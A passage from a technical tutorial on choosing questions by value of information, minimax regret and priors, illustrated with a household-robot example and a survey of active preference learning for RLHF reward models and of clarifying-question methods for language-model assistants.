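score = P(permitted) × share of blocking groups that contain it + P(forbidden) × share of routes that contain it

Suppose the user permits the door with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box with probability 0.6 each. The door then scores 0.75, and the carpet and the box score 0.5 each. A robot that asks about the door first needs 1.7 questions on average. A robot that focused on the route most likely to be safe would ask about the carpet or the box first and need 2.24 on average.

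This score can mislead the robot when a safe plan is unlikely. If the probabilities are 0.9 for the door and 0.1 for the others, the robot still asks about the door first and needs 2.71 questions on average. With a second score, which estimates how many questions remain, it starts with the carpet or the box and needs 2.09. In simulations, using the second score also brought the number of questions closer to the minimum possible. With 14 carpets, finding the optimal question took about 41 seconds, far longer than computing either score.

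### What a prior buys and what a wrong one costs

A prior stops the robot from giving too much weight to unlikely rewards. Suppose only 1% of users have a leak, and the rest are equally likely to care about each room. With this prior, the robot carries out M, which has an expected value of 2.97. The minimax-regret plan is still D, which has an expected value of only 0.12.

Being able to ask makes the difference much smaller. If a question takes half a point off the reward, the Bayesian robot doesn't ask "D or M?", because its EVOI is only 0.12. The minimax-regret robot does ask, because 3 points less regret outweighs the half point lost. It gets 2.59 points on average, which is 0.38 fewer than the Bayesian robot gets when the prior is correct. But if 25% of users have a leak and the prior is 1%, the Bayesian robot averages 2.25 points and the minimax-regret robot averages 4.75. In this example,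 trusting a wrong prior therefore loses 2.5 points, much more than the 0.38 lost by ignoring a correct one.

Minimax regret is sensitive to which reward functions are included. Suppose someone adds a user who values a clean kitchen at 100 points, M at 75, E at 50 and D at 0. The minimax-regret plan switches from D to A. But if a Bayesian robot gave this user a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected value of each plan would change by about 0.01 points or less.

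The guarantee also covers only the plans the robot compared. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a limit on regret for one set of policies doesn't generally hold for another. After the answer "tidy", the household robot's regret is at most 1, but if it had time to clean only one room next week, its regret could be 4. The paper adds that one can't tell in advance how many questions the regret approach will need to reach a given limit.

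Choosing questions by their worst answer can also make the robot stop asking too soon. Suppose it can ask only "Is it the kitchen?", "Is it the study?" and "Is it the hall?" A "no" to any of these leaves the maximum regret at 4, so no single question is worth asking by this measure, even though asking all three would reveal the true reward.

Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, found that this happens often. In a simulated auction with utilities between 0 and 1, their program stopped after at most five questions, with an average maximum regret of 0.8. They then tried a compromise that uses a prior only to estimate how likely each answer is. The program asks the question expected to reduce maximum regret the most, but still chooses its decision by minimax regret. With equal probabilities, asking about the kitchen would reduce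 maximum regret by an expected 1 point, so the household robot would no longer stall. In the auction, maximum regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions with this method.

A wrong prior then makes the program ask more questions but doesn't weaken the guarantee. To test this, Wang and Boutilier simulated travellers with similar tastes choosing flights. With a prior that roughly matched those tastes, the program always found the best flight within four questions. With a uniform prior, which was wrong for these travellers, regret still fell very quickly.

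## Learned reward models and questions in ordinary language

The household robot can calculate the EVOI of any question exactly, because it has only six plans and four reward candidates. A chat assistant is more complicated. Its policy is a language model that can reply to any request, and its reward function is usually a second neural network, called a reward model, which scores each reply. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people pick the reply they prefer from each pair, and developers train the reward model to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher.

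EVOI is impractical to calculate when the reward model is a neural network. Each setting of the network's weights is a different reward function, so the candidates can't be put in a short list. Bayes' rule has no exact solution for so many weights, and replanning after each possible answer means retraining the language model. Suppose a developer has 16 replies to each of 64 requests and wants to choose one pair of replies per request to ask about. Each request has 120 possible pairs, and each pair has two possible answers, so scoring every pair by EVOI would take 15,360 training runs.

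Researchers therefore approximate the belief with a few networks that fit the answers so far, and search only a sample of the possible questions. They use a language model to simulate how a user might answer a question asked in ordinary language. To avoid replanning, most choose questions by information gain or another measure of uncertainty.

### Approximating the belief

The most common substitute for the belief is an *ensemble*, a group of networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same answers. If their predictions differ, those answers aren't enough to determine the right prediction. An ensemble of complete language models would take too much computation. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) instead runs the text through one fixed language model and trains several small networks,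 called adapters, on its output. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to a reward model with nine billion parameters, which increases its size by less than 5%.

The method in *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) needs only one network. It treats the network's last layer as a linear model of the reward and uses an approximate formula from statistics to estimate the uncertainty in that layer's weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* uses a probability distribution over a small subspace of the network's weights. In robot-control tasks, this did as well as or better than four widely used alternatives, both in how few comparisons it needed and in how well its probabilities matched the answers.

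Another option is to do most of the computation in advance. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains one network on many simulated problems so that it can then update a belief and choose the next question in a single pass. The network is trained to maximise the total information from a series of questions, so it isn't myopic, but the score still doesn't measure whether that information improves decisions.

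Robots also need a substitute for replanning. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains ensembles to predict the reward, the effects of the robot's actions and the value of what comes later. The robot simulates many short trajectories, picks the one with the highest total of expected value and uncertainty, which favours both good behaviour and learning, and carries out its first action. On simulated robot tasks, UBP2 learned from less data than methods that didn't model the effects of actions or didn't reward uncertainty.

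An ensemble can only capture uncertainty about differences that are present in its inputs. If the fixed language model represents two replies identically, every adapter gives them the same score. The ensemble then shows no disagreement about which is better, even if users would prefer one of them.

### Choosing which replies people should compare

Melo and colleagues call their method BAL-PM. It selects from a large pool of pairs of replies and starts with the information gain about the reward, which for an ensemble of K networks is

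U = H( (1/K) Σ pᵢ ) − (1/K) Σ H(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that network i assigns to a person choosing the first reply, and H(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probability p. If one network predicts 90% and another 10%, the average is 50% and U is 0.53 bits. If both predict 50%, U is zero because their predictions are the same.

People usually compare replies in large batches, so the developer has to pick many pairs before seeing any answers. The pairs with the highest U may be about the same request, and one answer might have settled most of them. BAL-PM therefore adds a term that favours requests unlike those it has already selected:

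score = U + β [ log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d ]

The position x of a request comes from the language model's internal features, of which there are d. D(x) is large if few other requests lie near x, and n(x) is the number of nearby requests that the method has already selected. The function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and β sets the weight of the whole term. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run all the requests and replies through the fixed language model once and store their features.
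2. Train the adapters on the comparisons people have made so far.
3. Calculate U for every remaining pair.
4. Add the pair with the highest score to the batch, update the counts n(x), and repeat until the batch is full.
5. Collect people's choices and return to step 2 with fresh adapters.

The researchers tested this on choices people had already made between summaries of Reddit posts. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer comparisons than random selection to predict unseen choices equally well. On summaries of news articles, which the adapters had not been trained on, it needed 68% fewer. Choosing pairs by U alone helped on the news articles but was no better than random on the Reddit posts, where about 30% of the requests in a typical batch were repeats. The reduction on Reddit posts was about the same with fixed language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters as with one of 7 billion.

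Because the choices came from real people, this is good evidence that BAL-PM reduces the number of comparisons a reward model needs. But its score measures only uncertainty, and the researchers didn't train a language model with the resulting reward model, so the test doesn't show whether an assistant's replies would improve.

The score that Shen and colleagues recommend also measures only uncertainty. They choose the batch of pairs with the largest value of

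det Σ p(1 − p) (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the last-layer features of the two replies and p is the predicted probability that a person will choose the first. The determinant is large if the pairs differ from each other in many ways and the answers are hard to predict. Two identical replies add nothing, because φ₁ − φ₂ is then zero. A simpler rule, which picks the pairs with p closest to 50%, would rate identical replies as highly as possible, just as volume removal does.

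They compared eight scores on two datasets with three language models. The determinant score and a version of it that accounts for earlier comparisons gave the best and most stable results. In one test, the reward model picked the best of 500 replies, which is closer to a final action than predicting choices is. However, they used other reward models in place of people. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a further improvement in a similar test with eight replies per request, but its method's advantage over the determinant approach was smaller than over another method, Selective Sampling.

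### When random selection does as well

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports a larger saving. A program needed far fewer comparisons when it used *double Thompson sampling*, which draws two reward functions from the belief and shows the best reply under each. Similarly, the household robot might draw the kitchen and leak candidates and offer A and D.

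Asghari and colleagues generate 16 replies to each request and choose the pair for which the 100 networks disagree most about which reply a person would pick. In one example, the request is to say whether a comment is positive or negative. The least useful pair of replies is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful is "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. Here the researchers evaluated the final action by measuring how often a judge preferred the trained model's replies. The tenfold reduction isn't all due to better questions, because the new method also updated the language model as the answers came in, while the standard method collected all its replies from the original model. The same reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, both supplied the answers and judged the results. The researchers' larger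 figure, a thousandfold reduction with a million comparisons, is an extrapolation.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its selection rule, taken from work such as *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), picks the requests for which the language model is least certain what to write, then the pairs of replies with the largest predicted difference in reward. Across four language models and several AI judges, this rule gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, and each round of selecting pairs and training took about 20 times as long.

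Active selection did help in one fragile setting. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B to be harmless using random pairs, its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, the score barely changed. The study doesn't rule out a benefit from better selection rules, since it tested only one, which had no ensemble to show where the reward was uncertain. It also tested no language model above seven billion parameters. The researchers suggest that replies from the current language model are already so informative that random pairs are hard to improve on.

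Comparisons with obvious answers can also help train a language model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) look for pairs of replies that differ greatly in quality. One of their methods draws two reward functions from the belief and pairs the best reply under one with the worst reply under the other. Using replies from 30 language models, judged by another language model, their approach matched or beat fixed selection rules with as little as one sixth of the annotated data.

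One of the fixed rules in their study pairs a small model's reply with a large model's and treats the large model's as better without asking anyone. This can work well with DPO, even though a question whose answer is certain has an EVOI of zero. The language model learns from the contrast between the two texts, so a comparison can be a useful training example without revealing anything new about what people want.

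### How an assistant can choose a clarifying question

Once an assistant is in use, it can ask the user what a request means. Several methods choose these questions by information gain. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, pick the question that should narrow the possible solutions most. They found that this clarified tasks better than having a language model reason only about the questions. *BED-LLM* (2025) keeps a set of guesses about the answer and removes those that conflict with the conversation so far. In *CLAIM* (2026), several language models answer the request before and after a simulated reply from the user, and the program chooses the question that makes their answers agree most. All three methods score a question only by how much it reduces uncertainty.

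REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, scores the improvement in the final action. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Please sort the house out before I get back." The assistant would decide what to do as follows:

1. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants, such as a clean kitchen or a repaired leak. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation, and these ratings, divided by their total, become the belief.
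2. The language model drafts an action and scores it against each guess. The average score, weighted by the belief, is the value of acting now.
3. The language model writes several possible questions.
4. For each question and each guess, it simulates the answer of a user who wants that outcome.
5. After each simulated answer, it updates the belief, drafts a new action and scores it.
6. The assistant averages these scores for each question and subtracts a penalty for long messages. If the best question is worth more than acting now, the assistant asks it.

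With five guesses and five questions, the method simulates 25 short conversations each time. Unlike exact Bayesian updating, it can also add a guess that was missing at the start, because the language model may write new ones after each answer.

The researchers tested this on ambiguous factual questions. GPT-4o-mini played a user with one particular meaning in mind and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. Here are some of the results for an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B:

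| Method | Average number of questions | Score of final answer |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, strict limit on message length | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, loose limit | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, strict limit | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, loose limit | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Ask until confident enough | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Let the language model decide | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Let it decide, using 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |

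REVOIR did better than information gain under both limits, and it asked far fewer questions when the limit was loose. But the differences in score were small, and the highest score came from generating 20 responses, taking a majority vote on whether to ask or answer, and picking the best response from the majority. Even a version of Llama that was given the correct answer and paraphrased it scored only 0.62.

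REVOIR's performance also depends on its prior. In the household planning tests, it satisfied 56–59% of a user's preferences when examples of other users' preferences guided its guesses, and about 50% without them. The lower score roughly matched that of an assistant that always asked, but REVOIR asked an eleventh as many questions. No real users took part in either test. When the researchers checked the factual test's simulated user against human judgments, people agreed with it about whether an answer was acceptable in 72 of 89 cases.

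### Asking too much and too little

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses two guessing games to show that an assistant that asks questions until it is confident enough needs a different confidence threshold when the stakes change. The assistant earns 1 point for naming the right animal in one game and 10 points for naming the right disease in the other, and it loses 0.05 points for each question. At 90% confidence, learning more could raise its expected score by at most 0.1 points in the animal game, which equals the penalty for two questions, and by at most 1 point in the disease game, which equals the penalty for 20.

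Their method asks the question with the highest EVOI after subtracting its cost, so this score also measures improvement in the final action. A language model estimates the belief and predicts how the user would answer. Across these games, flight recommendations and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without any tuning of its own. The researchers then varied the cost of a question in the guessing games, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

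| Cost per question | Reward with EVOI | Reward with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

In the last row, the best alternative was to ask nothing. An assistant that estimates the value of its questions exactly, and asks only when that value exceeds the cost, can't do worse on average than one that never asks. The loss of 0.96 therefore suggests that the language model overestimated the value of its questions.

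Poor calibration may be part of the reason. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. Dong and colleagues found that the language models were reasonably well calibrated about animals but less so about diseases, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much.

Assistants that reason without an explicit calculation can instead ask too few questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini decide whether to ask, it asked very few questions at medium reasoning effort and above. They found similar trends in other reasoning models. The extra reasoning seems to have gone into improving the answer to the question as written rather than checking what the user meant. With the same language model, information gain and the confidence rule led to 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR, for answers of similar quality.

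### Which guarantees carry over

Averaging the rewards before planning still works when the ensemble serves as the belief. This holds even if developers penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as they usually do in RLHF, because the penalty doesn't depend on the reward.

The scale of the reward is less trustworthy. Reward models usually assume logistic errors with γ = 1, so their estimates of how much people care depend on how consistently people choose. Almost everyone might pick a reply without a spelling mistake, even if few would mind the mistake much. The reward model would then give spelling a large weight, and EVOI calculated from that model would overvalue questions about spelling.

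The theorem about policy questions holds for any fixed number of answers, but an assistant that can ask open questions isn't limited to a fixed number. If the household robot asks "What matters most to you?", the user can name any of the four candidates. This question has an EVOI of 2.75, compared with 2 for the best question with two answers. In RLHF, a policy question would ask which of two language models someone prefers across all requests. Comparing two replies to one request is more like a trajectory question, which has no general guarantee.

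The greedy guarantee covers only the options the program has sampled, and only if the score has diminishing returns. The logarithm of Shen and colleagues' determinant has diminishing returns if one adds a fixed term for the prior and holds the predicted probabilities constant. But to save time, they use an approximation that scores each pair separately, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their batches. Even if it did, it would cover information about the reward model's weights, not the quality of the replies.

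The result that asking can't lower the expected value needs an extra condition, because the assistant may fail to find the best action even after a helpful answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version for an assistant that drafts K actions and keeps the best. Suppose each draft has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being within ε of the best possible value, and all values lie within a range of width R. The expected loss from imperfect drafting is then at most

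ε + (R − ε) δᴷ

For example, suppose the household robot asks "D or M?" and each plan it then drafts has a 0.8 probability of being the best one. With a single draft, it could lose up to 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 points on average, more than the question's EVOI of 2. With two independent drafts, it could lose at most 0.2² × 12 = 0.48 points on average, so asking is still worthwhile.

This proof also assumes that the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which a language model may not do. Suppose the robot considers the question "Did you have a good day?", and the language model raises the probability of a leak from 25% to 40% whatever the simulated answer is. The robot would then plan to repair the leak, for an expected 4.8 points, and the question would seem to have an EVOI of 1.55 even though the answer reveals nothing about the leak. A developer can catch this error by averaging the beliefs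 that follow the simulated answers, with each belief weighted by the probability of its answer. If the average differs from the belief before the question, the estimated EVOI is unreliable.
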